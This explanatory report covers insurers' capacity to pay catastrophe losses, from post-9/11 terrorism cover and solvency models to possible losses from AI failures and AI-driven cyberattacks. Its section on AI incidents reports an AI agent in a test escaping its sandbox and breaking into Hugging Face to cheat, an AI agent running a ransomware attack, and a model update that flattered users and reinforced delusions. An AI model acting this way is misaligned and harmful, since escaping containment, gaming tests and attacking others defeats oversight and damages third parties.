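Before the September 11 attacks, US commercial policies covered terrorism by default, and insurers charged little or nothing for it. They had set aside no reserves for the risk and could not estimate how often attacks would happen or how large they would be. City St George's, a university in London, explains that attackers aim to concentrate harm, so the risks are not independent and pooling them offers less protection. The possible loss also had no obvious ceiling. Warren Buffett, who ran the insurance group Berkshire Hathaway, wrote in November 2001 that a nuclear attack could have cost insurers $1 trillion, more than the net worth of all the world's property-casualty insurers.

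Reinsurers began excluding terrorism from their contracts on 1 January 2002. About 70% of the contracts had expired the day before, so most primary insurers lost their terrorism cover at once. Primary insurers then asked state regulators for permission to exclude terrorism too, and 45 states had granted it by August 2002. The other five, New York, California, Texas, Florida and Georgia, accounted for about 36% of US commercial premiums. No state allowed insurers to exclude terrorism from workers' compensation, so some insurers limited their risk by avoiding employers with more than 50 workers in one place.

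In early 2002, insurers still offered some terrorism cover, but with limits of $150 million or less even on the most valuable buildings. The annual price was often 7% to 10% of the amount covered, for something that owners had been getting almost free. Reinsurers had also withdrawn terrorism cover in Britain in the early 1990s, after Irish Republican Army bombings.

The lack of terrorism cover hurt construction, but no good estimate exists of how many projects stopped for this reason alone. Banks usually require insurance before they lend on a commercial building, and in May 2002 a report by the Joint Economic Committee of Congress found that the lack of cover was stopping some property and construction deals. However, the economy did not collapse on 1 January, as insurers' warnings had suggested it might, and a *Wall Street Journal* columnist mocked the idea that lenders would simply stop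 lending. Congress asked for concrete examples, but insurers could not discuss their clients and few owners wanted to admit that their buildings had no cover.

The government's closure of the airspace stopped commercial flights on 11 September, although Trout and colleagues attribute the grounding to the withdrawal of insurance. The loss of insurance could have grounded airlines again, but the government took over the risk within ten days. On 21 September, President Bush signed a rescue law that gave airlines $5 billion in cash and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. It also required the government to pay terrorism losses above $100 million for 180 days and to reimburse airlines for higher premiums.

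Cover for other businesses returned more slowly. In November 2002, Congress passed a law under which the government shares terrorism losses with insurers. According to figures from the broker Marsh, cited by Hartwig and Wilkinson, 27% of companies bought terrorism cover for their property in 2003, and 61% did in 2009.

### How much of the loss came from fear

Trout and colleagues, in their report for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, estimate that the attacks cost $150 billion in 2026 dollars and attribute most of that to a "fear factor". They use this to argue that most of the cost of an AI disaster would come from changed behaviour.

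Direct loss of life and property made up $56 billion of that total, and fear caused only part of the other $94 billion. Insurers paid $11 billion for business interruption (about $20 billion in 2026 dollars), mostly to firms that could not trade because their premises were destroyed, damaged or closed. New York's cleanup and related costs were another $14 billion (about $26 billion in 2026 dollars). If the total includes both, fear accounts for at most $48 billion, or about a third of the total. That $48 billion also includes losses from the closure of the airspace and from the US recession that had already begun. It is a rough estimate, because the total and the two figures subtracted from it come from separate studies.

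The Milken Institute's larger early estimate of the total supports their claim better. It approached $200 billion at the time, or about $370 billion in 2026 dollars. After the same damage, interruption and cleanup costs are subtracted, roughly 70% is left for other lost output. However, an estimate made so soon after the attacks could easily be too high.

New York City's own figures, reported by Hartwig, show a loss to the city of $83 billion, made up of $39 billion in lost output, $30 billion in lost capital and $14 billion in cleanup costs. Lost output was less than half the total, and some of it came from the destruction of offices. The city's loss comes to about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, as much as Trout and colleagues' total for the whole country. Both figures can be roughly right, because a firm that moved from Manhattan to New Jersey was a loss to the city but hardly one to the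 country.

The evidence suggests that changed behaviour caused between a third and 70% of the economic loss. Whether it was the largest cost depends on which total one uses. Insurers paid about $60 billion in 2026 dollars, which is 40% of the lower total and 16% of the higher one.

### How fast insurers rebuilt their capital

A loss of about a tenth of industry capital can bankrupt many insurers or hardly any. Hurricane Andrew and the September 11 attacks both caused losses of about that size. By the usual count, Andrew bankrupted eleven insurers, mostly small companies with too many policies in southern Florida. State Farm's home insurance subsidiary survived with money from its parent. After the attacks, according to Hartwig, no primary insurer had failed by July 2002, and only one reinsurer had, the Japanese company Taisei. It had sold too much aviation reinsurance and also lost money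 on an unrelated airliner crash in New York in November 2001.

The difference was how widely insurers had spread the risk. By July 2002, 119 insurers and reinsurers around the world had announced losses from the attacks, and about $27 billion of the claims passed through reinsurance. The largest companies generally had the largest losses. Share prices fell across the industry, but *Catastrophic Events, Parameter Uncertainty and the Breakdown of Implicit Long-Term Contracting* reports that they recovered after the first week for insurers with strong financial ratings but not for weaker ones.

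US insurers' surplus rose from about $390 billion to more than $425 billion during 2005, the year of Hurricane Katrina, because investment income more than made up for what insurers lost on claims and expenses. Within months of the storm, investors also set up several new reinsurers in Bermuda, attracted by higher prices for hurricane cover.

The recovery after 2001 was almost as fast, even though US property-casualty insurers had just made their first annual loss, $7.9 billion. Forty insurers raised $20.5 billion between the September 11 attacks and the end of the year. By mid-July 2002, 66 firms had raised $28 billion, equal to 86% of the final insured loss, and 47 more deals worth $16.4 billion were pending. Higher prices attracted investors. The cost of risk for US businesses, mainly insurance premiums and the losses they bear themselves, rose by an estimated 15% in 2001 and 30% in 2002.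 About half of the 2002 rise was unrelated to terrorism, since insurers had undercharged for years. Most of the new money went into specialist insurance and reinsurance where cover was scarce, and little went directly into insuring terrorism.

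## How much of a single loss insurers could pay

US property-casualty insurers have about $1.3 trillion of capital, but a much smaller loss would leave some claims unpaid, because each company pays only the claims on its own policies. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, explains in *Insurers' Ability to Pay Catastrophe Claims* (2000) that this is why no single disaster could draw on all of the industry's resources. GAO compared modelled losses for the ten states with the most to lose against the net worth of the insurers operating there, and found that some of those insurers might lose a large part of their assets.

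### Two insurers and a loss of 80

Suppose insurers A and B each have 50 to spend, counting capital and collected premiums, and a disaster causes insured losses of 80. Together they have 100, which is enough to cover the loss, but whether they can pay it in full depends on how much of it each one insured.

Suppose two insurers, A and B, each have 50 available to pay claims, and together they owe 80. If each owes 40, policyholders get all 80. If A owes 70 and B owes 10, A pays 50 and goes bankrupt, B pays 10, and policyholders get only 60. B still has 40 left, but A's customers have no claim on it.

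| Money held by A and B | Claims on A and B | Paid | Unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 40 and 40 | 80 | 0 |
| 50 and 50 | 70 and 10 | 60 | 20 |
| 80 and 20 | 40 and 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 80 and 20 | 64 and 16 | 80 | 0 |

In the third row, splitting the loss evenly doesn't help because B is too small to pay half. The industry can pay the most when each insurer's share of the claims matches its share of the industry's money.

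Reinsurance can bring this about. If A and B agree beforehand that each will pay half of the other's claims, each owes 40 regardless of whose customers the disaster hits. The economist Karl Borch proved more generally in 1962 that if insurers dislike risk and can trade it with each other at no cost, each ends up with a fixed proportion of all the industry's losses. The industry then behaves like one large company and pays every claim until its premiums and capital are gone.

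*Can insurers pay for the "big one"?* (Cummins, Doherty and Lo, 2002) uses Borch's result to measure capacity, defined as the resources that insurers can deliver for an industry loss of a given size. Its condition for maximum capacity is that every insurer's losses, after reinsurance, are perfectly correlated with the industry's. Capital must also be held by the insurers that bear the losses. If A always took seven-eighths of any loss, its losses would be perfectly correlated with the industry's, but the loss of 80 would still leave 20 unpaid.

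Real insurers are far from this ideal. In a paper on catastrophe insurance, Lakdawalla and Zanjani note that insurers do not spread risk as evenly as Borch's result suggests. Part of the reason is that trading risk is expensive. Cummins, Doherty and Lo estimated that in the ten years before their study, reinsurance cost on average 65% more than the claims it was expected to pay.

### The response function

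No one knows in advance how claims from a disaster would be divided among some 2,000 insurers, so Cummins, Doherty and Lo estimated the division from each company's past results. Dionne and Desjardins (2022) describe the method and apply it to newer data in *A Re-examination of the U.S. Insurance Market's Capacity to Pay Catastrophe Losses*.

Insurer *i* has resources Aᵢ, which are its expected claims E(Lᵢ), paid for by premiums, plus its capital Qᵢ. It pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

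payment = min(Lᵢ, Aᵢ), where Aᵢ = E(Lᵢ) + Qᵢ

For an industry loss of L, the method first estimates what the insurer is likely to owe. This depends on ρᵢ, the correlation between its losses and the industry's, and on the standard deviations of the two, σᵢ and σ:

mᵢ = E(Lᵢ) + ρᵢ (σᵢ / σ) (L − E(L))

The insurer's actual claims could be higher or lower than mᵢ, with a standard deviation of sᵢ = σᵢ √(1 − ρᵢ²). If losses follow a normal distribution, its average payment is:

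Rᵢ(L) = Aᵢ − sᵢ [Cᵢ N(Cᵢ) + n(Cᵢ)], where Cᵢ = (Aᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ

N is the cumulative normal distribution and n is its density. The term after the minus sign is the average amount the insurer has left over. Adding up Rᵢ for all insurers gives the response function, the amount the industry would pay for each size of loss.

Suppose an insurer expects $4 billion of claims and has $6 billion of capital, so it can pay up to $10 billion. Its claims have a standard deviation of $2 billion and a correlation of 0.5 with the industry's. The industry expects $400 billion of claims, with a standard deviation of $40 billion, but a disaster raises the total to $600 billion.

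1. The insurer is likely to owe 4 + 0.5 × (2/40) × 200 = $9 billion.
2. The standard deviation around that figure is 2 × √0.75 = $1.73 billion.
3. C is (10 − 9)/1.73 = 0.58, so there is a 28% chance that the insurer owes more than it has.
4. Its average payment is 10 − 1.73 × 0.752 = $8.7 billion.

The missing $0.3 billion comes from cases in which the insurer owes more than $10 billion and runs out of money. A higher correlation reduces this uncertainty.

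### Estimates for the United States

The data come from the annual statements that US insurers file with regulators. Cummins, Doherty and Lo used 15 years of results up to 1997. Dionne and Desjardins used ten years for each estimate and removed the upward trend in claims, because expected growth is not a shock. They calculated the correlations directly for companies with complete records (1,667 in 1997 and 1,509 in 2020) and used regressions to estimate them for the rest. *A re-examination of the US insurance market capacity to pay catastrophe losses* (Desjardins and Dionne, 2025) added results for 2023.

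The table shows their estimates for companies with complete records. Each loss is on top of the year's ordinary claims.

| Extra loss | Share paid, 1997 | Share paid, 2020 | Share paid, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 93.3% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| $200 billion | 81.3% | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| $300 billion | 70.9% | 94.1% | 95.8% |
| $400 billion | 62.2% | 88.5% | 92.7% |
| $500 billion | Not estimated | 82.7% | 89.6% |
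| $600 billion | Not estimated | 77.1% | 86.5% |

The 1997 results are close to those of the original study, which found that insurers could pay between 78.6% and 84.0% of a $200 billion loss. The higher figure comes from treating each insurance group as one company, which in effect assumes that a parent would always rescue a failing subsidiary.

In 2023 these insurers had $1.21 trillion of capital, twice the largest loss in the table, yet the model leaves part of that loss unpaid. The unpaid amount depends on what the percentages refer to. Dionne and Desjardins define them as the payment divided by the total owed at that level of loss, and their curves include ordinary claims. Read literally, the 1.8% left unpaid in 2023 after a $200 billion disaster is about $15 billion, because the total owed is $860 billion once ordinary claims are included. If it were 1.8% of the disaster alone, it would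 be less than $4 billion. For the $600 billion loss, the unpaid amount is $170 billion on the first reading and $81 billion on the second.

The improvement since 1997 is real, since capital more than tripled while claims roughly tripled. The gain between 2020 and 2023 is less convincing. Estimated capacity rose even though insurers had less capital for each dollar of claims, partly because the average correlation between a company's losses and the industry's rose from 0.24 to 0.36. The industry's claims also grew by 37% in those three years. If general inflation in repair costs drove much of that growth, it would have raised most insurers' claims together, which would have increased the measured correlation without making insurers any better at sharing the cost of a disaster.

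Three other features of the estimates affect how far to trust them:

- **Normal distribution.** Dionne and Desjardins acknowledge that the assumption of normally distributed losses may overstate capacity, because real catastrophe losses include more extreme outcomes.
- **Double counting.** The 2025 paper puts the capital of all US insurers at $1.23 trillion at the end of 2023, which is more than Verisk's $1.13 trillion for June 2025. The paper probably does not adjust for stacking, which would also overstate capacity.
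- **Reinsurance.** The losses are net of reinsurance, so the original disaster could be larger. If reinsurers outside the sample paid a fifth of the claims, a $200 billion loss in the table would correspond to an insured loss of $250 billion.

How much insurers could pay also depends on where the loss occurs. The working-paper version of *Can Insurers Pay for the "Big One"?* estimated that in 1997 the industry could pay at least 92.8% of a $100 billion national catastrophe, but only 89.7% of a Florida hurricane of the same size. With the capital insurers had in 1991, the figures were 79.6% and 72.2%. An AI-caused loss might be concentrated by type of policy instead of by region. The correlations in these studies come mostly from storms, road accidents and ordinary lawsuits, so they are little help in predicting which companies would owe the claims.

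Capital has also become more concentrated. One company held 18% of the industry's capital ($225.6 billion) in 2023, compared with 10% for the largest company in 1997. If a disaster produces few claims on that company, almost a fifth of the industry's capital is unavailable to pay for the losses.

### Higher prices, withdrawn cover and bankruptcy

A loss can disrupt insurance long before insurers run out of money. GAO warned that a catastrophe can harm insurers and their customers even if every claim is paid. It therefore helps to distinguish a loss that raises prices from one that makes insurers withdraw cover and one that bankrupts many of them.

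Gallagher Re estimated in April 2026 that it would take an insured loss of at least $115 billion to raise catastrophe reinsurance prices significantly, Araullo reports. That is about 9% of US insurers' capital. It also exceeds the $105 billion industry loss implied by the catastrophe budgets of the reinsurers that S&P follows, so one such event would use up their budgets for the year. Prices would rise because reinsurers had lost their profit, even though most of their capital was intact.

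The market was far from that point in September 2026, after the Kumamoto earthquake and Hurricane Lala. Bender (2026), writing for S&P in *Viewpoint*, expected reinsurance prices to remain under pressure through 2027. Evans (2026) reported in *Reinsurance rate declines may slow by 2028* that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought prices might not reach their lowest point until 2030.

High prices last longer when insurers take longer to replace their capital. Froot and O'Connell's study of catastrophe reinsurance prices cites research by Gron and Lucas, which found that insurers raise little money by issuing securities when their net worth falls. The rapid fundraising after the September 11 attacks is evidence against this, although much of that money went to new or specialist companies.

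Whether insurers stop selling cover after a large loss depends on whether they think they can estimate the next one, so no single dollar figure marks the point at which they withdraw. Hurricane Katrina cost insurers almost twice as much as the September 11 attacks, but investors rushed to fund new hurricane cover. Within four months of the attacks, reinsurers excluded terrorism, although the industry could afford the claims. In October 2001, Insurance Journal reported that insurance experts at the Wharton business school agreed insurers could cope with a loss of $30 billion to $40 billion, but were unsure whether insurers could pay for the next attack.

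Insurers sometimes sell less cover after losses that fell on other insurers. In the United States, state guaranty funds pay the unpaid claims of bankrupt insurers and charge the surviving insurers in the same state. In the example above, such a fund would make B pay some of the 20 that A could not. Abramson, Sastry and colleagues (2025) found in *Insurance Guaranty Funds* that these charges lead solvent, well-capitalised insurers to sell less cover in states where others have failed. Selling less reduces their share of the charges and delays payment. The funds therefore increase how much of a loss the industry pays, but reduce the cover available for later losses.

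The original study estimated that a $100 billion catastrophe in 1997 would bankrupt 136 of 2,256 companies, or 30 of 1,248 if each group is counted as one company. With insurers' 1991 capital, it would have bankrupted 216 companies, or 108 groups.

There are two rough ways to update the $100 billion figure. First, it was 27% of US insurers' capital in 1997, and 27% of their capital in June 2026 is about $350 billion. Second, insurers could pay about 93% of a $100 billion loss in 1997, and the model estimates that they could pay the same share of a $400 billion loss in 2023. Both methods suggest that it would now take a loss of $350 billion to $400 billion to cause bankruptcies on this scale, provided that claims spread across companies as they have in the past. A much smaller loss could have the same effect if claims were more concentrated, as happened when Hurricane Andrew bankrupted eleven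 insurers.

Insurers can also fail because they cannot raise cash in time. Hook's *A series of catastrophic events* describes a rehearsal in which major insurers faced about $200 billion of insured losses worldwide. The scenario combined a cyber event that cut power to 93 million Americans, a category five hurricane in Miami, a 16% fall in share prices and the default of a large reinsurer. The insurers found that the industry had enough liquid assets to cope. This is some reassurance about a cyber loss of that size, but the insurers were testing themselves, and the result doesn't show whether smaller companies would cope.

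Disasters have rarely been the main cause of insurer failures. Dionne and Desjardins cite a database of more than 1,000 US insurers that have failed since 1969, and natural disasters account for only 7% of those failures. Inadequate reserves, low prices and rapid growth were all more common causes. An insurer selling cover for a new risk such as AI could easily have all three problems.

### The dispute over pandemic business interruption

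In spring 2020, governments closed shops, restaurants and offices to slow the spread of Covid-19. Many of these businesses had business interruption insurance, and lawmakers in several US states proposed making insurers pay for their lost income. Insurers replied that the policies applied only when physical damage stopped a business from operating, and that paying for the lost income would bankrupt them.

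The figures came from the American Property Casualty Insurance Association (APCIA), the insurers' trade group. It first estimated $220 billion to $383 billion a month for businesses with 100 or fewer employees (InsuranceNewsNet, *American Property Casualty Insurance Association*), then revised this to $255 billion to $431 billion (InsuranceNewsNet, *American Property Casualty Insurance Association Releases New Business Interruption Analysis*). A further version included businesses with up to 500 employees and put the cost at $393 billion to $668 billion (InsuranceNewsNet, *Property Casualty Trade Group Updates Business Interruption Analysis*). APCIA compared all three estimates with the roughly $800 billion of surplus held by all US home, car and business insurers combined.

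| Estimate | Cost per month | Time to use up $800 billion |
|---|---|---|
| APCIA, up to 100 employees, first estimate | $220–383 billion | 2.1 to 3.6 months |
| APCIA, up to 100 employees, revised | $255–431 billion | 1.9 to 3.1 months |
| APCIA, under 500 employees | $393–668 billion | 1.2 to 2.0 months |
| Powell, small firms with cover | At most $120 billion | At least 6.7 months |
| Leverty, only policies without a pandemic exclusion | Millions of dollars | Centuries |

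The last two rows are the critics' figures. *U.S. insurers use lofty estimates to beat back coronavirus claims* (Scott and Barlyn, 2020), a Reuters article that Carrier Management (2020) also published, found that APCIA's estimate was a worst case. The estimate assumed that every small firm with business interruption cover could claim and that the pandemic would affect 60% to 90% of firms with fewer than 100 employees. Only about 40% of small firms had such cover, according to the Insurance Information Institute, and most of the policies explicitly excluded pandemics.

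Lawrence Powell, an insurance professor at the University of Alabama, calculated a maximum of $120 billion a month by assuming that half of small firms had cover. The same method would give about $96 billion with the Institute's figure of 40%. Tyler Leverty of the University of Wisconsin said the cost would be "in the millions per month" if the estimate counted only firms whose policies did not exclude pandemics. APCIA stood by its numbers and declined to comment on Powell's.

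The critics were right that APCIA's figure was not a forecast of what insurers owed under their existing policies. But APCIA was arguing against laws that would override the exclusions, and for that purpose Leverty's figure is too low. The relevant amount is what insurers would have owed if lawmakers had overridden the exclusions only for businesses that had bought cover. Powell's estimate comes closest to measuring it.

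Even $120 billion a month would have seriously threatened insurers, because only part of the $800 billion backed these policies. APCIA said that the largest business insurers held only a fraction of it. It also told New York legislators that business interruption insurers were only a portion of the commercial insurance industry, and that they would have pandemic losses on top of their other losses. After the September 11 attacks, Hartwig estimated that about a third of the industry's surplus backed the commercial policies likely to be hit by terrorism. If the same share backed business interruption policies in 2020, that was about $270 billion. Losses at Powell's maximum would have used that up in just over two months, and losses at APCIA's revised estimate in about one. This crude calculation applies the example of A and B to the whole country, with car and home insurers in the position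 of B.

Losses are better compared with insurers' surplus than with their assets, since insurers already owe most of their assets to existing policyholders. Kousky, Collier and colleagues, in *Preserving Small Business in the Aftermath of the Coronavirus Catastrophe*, described a cost of $220 billion to $431 billion a month as about 10% to 20% of insurers' assets. The same cost is 28% to 54% of surplus, using APCIA's figure of $800 billion.

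Longer closures would also have increased the losses. Using APCIA's revised estimate, Law360's *History Can Inform Pandemic Biz Interruption Insurance Cases* put the cost of a month and a half of closures at $383 billion to $647 billion and cited a potential 30 million claims. Hartwig told the US Senate in July 2021 that estimates of business interruption losses across the whole economy were as high as $1 trillion a month at the height of the pandemic. That was more than 200 times the $4.5 billion that insurers collected each month in commercial property premiums.

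APCIA's estimate helped to defeat the proposals. The council in Washington, D.C. dropped its plan after members raised fears of insolvency and a long court fight, and a New Jersey bill stalled while its sponsor waited for the industry to suggest an alternative. Policyholders had filed dozens of lawsuits by June 2020, and some lawyers thought the claims had merit because courts had previously made insurers pay when pollution or asbestos left a building unusable but undamaged. Insurers paid far less than APCIA's figures that year, and their capital grew about 7% in 2020, according to Desjardins and Dionne's data.

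## Loss estimates for AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of shared models

NotPetya, probably the most expensive cyberattack so far, cost about $10 billion in 2017, roughly a tenth of what Hurricane Katrina cost insurers alone. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster could do ten times as much direct damage as NotPetya and cost the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. Nobody has modelled such a disaster in detail. The estimate of lost output comes from older scenarios about a corrupted database and a blackout, neither involving AI, so real cyber losses are the best check on it.

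AI could cause thousands of claims at once if a defect in one model harmed every company that uses it, or if attackers used AI to exploit a weakness shared by many companies before anyone repaired it.

### One defect in a model that many companies use

According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of AI deployments. Elsewhere in the report they put the three companies' share of "the market" at 80%, which could mean spending, so the figure is approximate. The computers that run AI agents are also concentrated among a few companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide about 60% of cloud services.

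The cost of a shared failure depends on how the model fails. If a provider's service stops, its customers notice within minutes, and their losses grow with each hour of lost work. If a new version gives subtly wrong answers, customers may act on them for weeks, and the claims arrive later as lawsuits over bad advice. In a mild case in 2025, OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering, then reversed the change a week later because users found that the model reinforced people's delusions.

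A government can also take a model away from everyone. *AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, 2026), a paper from the cyber risk modelling company CyberCube, describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 became unavailable three days after its release in June 2026 and returned on 1 July, after weeks of negotiation with the US government. The paper calls this the first time that the government had directly forced a consumer AI model to shut down. Few businesses can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, but the same order against a model that companies had used for a year would do much more damage.

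Trout and colleagues argue that a failure at one provider would not reach all of its customers, because each provider runs several families of models that tend to fail in different ways, and because most companies that build AI applications keep a second provider's model as a backup.

A provider's market share overstates the damage from an outage, because some customers are unaffected and others can switch. As an example with invented percentages, suppose a provider serves 30% of the companies that use AI. A faulty update affects half of them, and half of those switch to a competitor within hours, so only 7.5% of AI-using companies have a long outage. Backups help much less if the model keeps running but gives wrong answers, because companies don't switch away from a model that seems to work. In the example, that failure would affect 15% of AI-using companies. Switching could also fail in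 a large outage if the other providers didn't have enough computing capacity for all the new customers at once.

Insurers don't know the real percentages. Laux and colleagues note that an outside scan can show that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for or what its agents have permission to do. Companies can answer a questionnaire about this when they buy a policy, but their answers soon go out of date. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re is worried about how far a failure could spread. A hurricane has a known area and an end date, but a model's defect can spread across countries and industries, and current methods model this poorly. Suppliers' contracts also tend to limit the suppliers' liability, so the companies that use the model would bear most of the loss.

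### Attacks that AI makes cheaper and more numerous

According to Laux and colleagues, AI has cut the time attackers need to turn a newly found software flaw into a working attack from months to hours. Between January and February 2026, an attacker used AI tools to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in at least 55 countries. The attacker used AI to search for exposed devices with weak passwords and found no new flaw. JadePuffer followed in July 2026, and Laux and colleagues call it the first documented ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish.

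Defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers. According to Trout and colleagues, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 with the help of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, compared with 258 in all of 2025. The danger is greatest after attackers can easily find such bugs but before ordinary companies install the fixes.

More attacks cost insurers money but don't by themselves create a catastrophe. The insurer in the earlier example has 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit and a 1% chance of a full claim in a year. If AI doubles that chance to 2% and the attacks are unrelated, average claims rise from $10 million to $20 million, and claims in the worst year out of 200 rise from $19 million to $32 million. The insurer must double its premiums, but the capital it needs rises only from $9 million to $12 million.

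A flaw shared by all of an insurer's 1,000 policyholders could cost it $1 billion, an average of $1 million per policyholder. The insurer's losses therefore depend heavily on how many companies an attacker can reach at once. The FortiGate attack reached hundreds in a few weeks by exploiting only weak passwords.

### What NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage cost

In June 2017, hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to the accounting program M.E.Doc. Most companies doing business in Ukraine had to use M.E.Doc or a similar program. The malware spread through its users' international networks and destroyed data on the computers it reached. Victims included the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a subsidiary of FedEx. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military.

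The usual figure of $10 billion for total losses from the NotPetya cyberattack is a White House estimate. The six largest losses that companies disclosed add up to only about $2.3 billion, including $870 million at Merck, so the rest depends on guesses about thousands of smaller victims.

Verisk's PCS unit estimated that insurers owed roughly $3 billion, about 30% of the White House total. Around 90% of that was silent cover, mostly under property policies. The insured loss was limited because few companies had bought cyber insurance by 2017 and some insurers refused to pay. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, but its insurers argued that the policies' exclusion for acts of war applied. A New Jersey appeals court sided with Merck in 2023, and the parties settled early the next year.

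The CrowdStrike outage is a closer model for a defective AI update than a cyberattack is, because it was an accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little over an hour, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

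Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly. Trout and colleagues put losses in the United States at "some tens of billions", but one of the two articles they cite reports the $5.4 billion estimate. If both figures are right, companies outside the Fortune 500 lost several times as much as those in it, which seems unlikely for a product sold heavily to large organisations.

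Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion. Other estimates in the insurance industry put cyber claims at between $0.3 billion and $1.5 billion. Three features of cyber policies kept the amount down:

- Cover for lost trade usually begins only after a waiting period, often 8 to 12 hours, and many companies had their main systems running again by then.
- Large companies bear the first several million dollars of a loss themselves, and their limits are low compared with what a day's interruption costs them.
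- Some policies cover only malicious attacks, or set a lower limit for accidental failures at a supplier.

Suppose an outage costs a company $1 million an hour for 20 hours, and its policy has a 10-hour waiting period and a $5 million retention. The company loses $20 million, $10 million of it after the waiting period, and the insurer pays $5 million, or 25% of the total. If the outage lasts only 12 hours, the insurer pays nothing. However many companies an AI outage hit, insurers would therefore pay a much smaller share of the losses if providers fixed it within a day than if it lasted a week.

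### What AI incidents have cost so far

The best-known incident of 2026 was the July breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a test, an OpenAI agent used previously unknown software bugs to escape its isolated environment, then broke into Hugging Face to find information that would help it cheat. Laux and colleagues list this breach, JadePuffer and similar incidents at Anthropic but give no costs, and no reliable public estimates seem to exist. The JadePuffer loss was probably small, because the agent encrypted one company's database.

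The AI incidents with known costs affected one company at a time. The engineering firm Arup lost $25.6 million in 2024 when an employee joined a video call on which every other participant was an AI-generated fake. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search results (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The largest known amount is the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors whose pirated books it had used for training. That settlement concerned how one company gathered data, and claims over a faulty model would be quite different.

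These incidents show that agents can break into other companies' systems unprompted. None was a catastrophe in the insurers' sense, and they provide almost no evidence of what a widespread failure would cost.

### Scenarios with losses in the trillions

Most of the well-known published loss scenarios come from the Centre for Risk Studies at the University of Cambridge. Its researchers use an economic model to estimate the largest losses, which they express as GDP at risk over five years.

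*Sybil Logic Bomb Cyber Catastrophe Scenario* (Ruffle, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) describes an attack through a fictional database company, Sybil, which has half of the world market and 300,000 business customers. A malicious employee hides code in a routine upgrade. For 15 months the code introduces small errors into customers' data and backups, until people stop trusting computer records, a condition the researchers call "information malaise". The estimated loss of world output over five years is $4.5 trillion in the standard version of the scenario and $15 trillion in the worst.

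The versions differ in the researchers' assumptions. Raising the "impact factor" from 1 to 1.75 nearly doubles the loss, from $4.5 trillion to $8.8 trillion. Keeping it at 1.75 and letting the code run undetected for 24 months instead of 15 raises the loss to $15 trillion. Time to discovery matters about as much as the severity of the damage, which is worrying for AI models that might give slightly wrong answers for a long time. But the falls in productivity, confidence and consumption were inputs to the economic model. The researchers assumed that people would lose trust and calculated what that would cost. They put the chance of such an event at about 1 in 100 a year, which they describe as very approximate.

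*Business Blackout*, a 2015 report by Lloyd's and Cambridge, describes a scenario in which hackers damage and disable 50 generators, leaving 93 million people in the north-eastern United States without power. It estimates the loss to the US economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Cyber attack on U.S. power grid reveals potentially catastrophic impact on insurance* (2015), that total covers damaged equipment, lost sales by electricity companies and other businesses, and losses further along supply chains. Insurers would owe $21.4 billion in the standard version and $71.1 billion in the most extreme, which is 9% of the economic loss in the first case and 7% or less in the second.

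The most recent of the large scenarios is an attack on a major payments system. Lloyd's (2023) and Cambridge estimated that such an attack would reduce world output by $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. According to *Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's, the estimate includes recovery costs, disruption in industries that rely on payments, lower productivity and weaker consumer confidence.

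| Severity | Probability | GDP at risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 3.32% | $2.2 trillion |
| Severe | 0.50% | About $9 trillion (implied) |
| Extreme | 0.12% | $16 trillion |
| Weighted average | 3.94% in total | $3.5 trillion |

Lloyd's weighted the three severities by probability, so the figure for the middle row can be calculated from the others. The mildest severity has 84% of the weight, so the $3.5 trillion headline figure is much nearer the bottom of the range than the top.

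The probabilities are harder to interpret because Lloyd's describes 3.32% as the chance of the event in the next five years, but also calls it a one-in-30-year event. A 3.32% chance over five years is about one in 150 per year. Lloyd's expected loss of $140 billion is therefore $28 billion a year if the probabilities cover five years, and $140 billion a year if they cover one. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* reports that British government research also found a catastrophic attack on the financial system unlikely.

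The estimated loss is far lower in a fourth Cambridge scenario, in which an infected email encrypts the data on nearly 30 million devices within 24 hours and companies pay a ransom or replace the machines. According to Professional Security, a British trade magazine, the attack would cost $85 billion to $193 billion and affect more than 600,000 businesses. The researchers estimate insured losses of $10 billion to $27 billion. The event resembles NotPetya on a larger scale, and victims still trust computers afterward, which largely explains why the total is in the billions.

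### Insurers' own models of a very bad year

To set their capital, insurers simulate losses on the cyber policies they have sold, much as they do for natural catastrophes. In 2023 the broker Guy Carpenter compared several commercial models of the world cyber insurance market, whose estimates of the one-in-200-year loss ranged from about $16 billion to $33 billion. The equivalent figure for natural catastrophes, interpolated from Verisk's estimates, is about $500 billion.

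The gap between $33 billion and the trillions in the scenarios exists mostly because the figures cover different losses. The modelled loss covers claims under cyber policies, up to the policy limits. It leaves out losses at uninsured companies, lost output and possibly claims on property or liability policies, which accounted for most of NotPetya's insured loss. The cyber market is also small, with annual premiums that Lloyd's put at just over $9 billion in 2022 and expected to reach between $13 billion and $25 billion by 2025.

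No comparable model for AI is public. Laux and colleagues group possible AI losses into six categories, from copyright disputes to failures in the supply chain of models and chips, so that insurers can check which of their policies would cover each. They consider supply-chain failure among the most systemic because it could affect every user of a model at once, but they give no dollar figure for any category.

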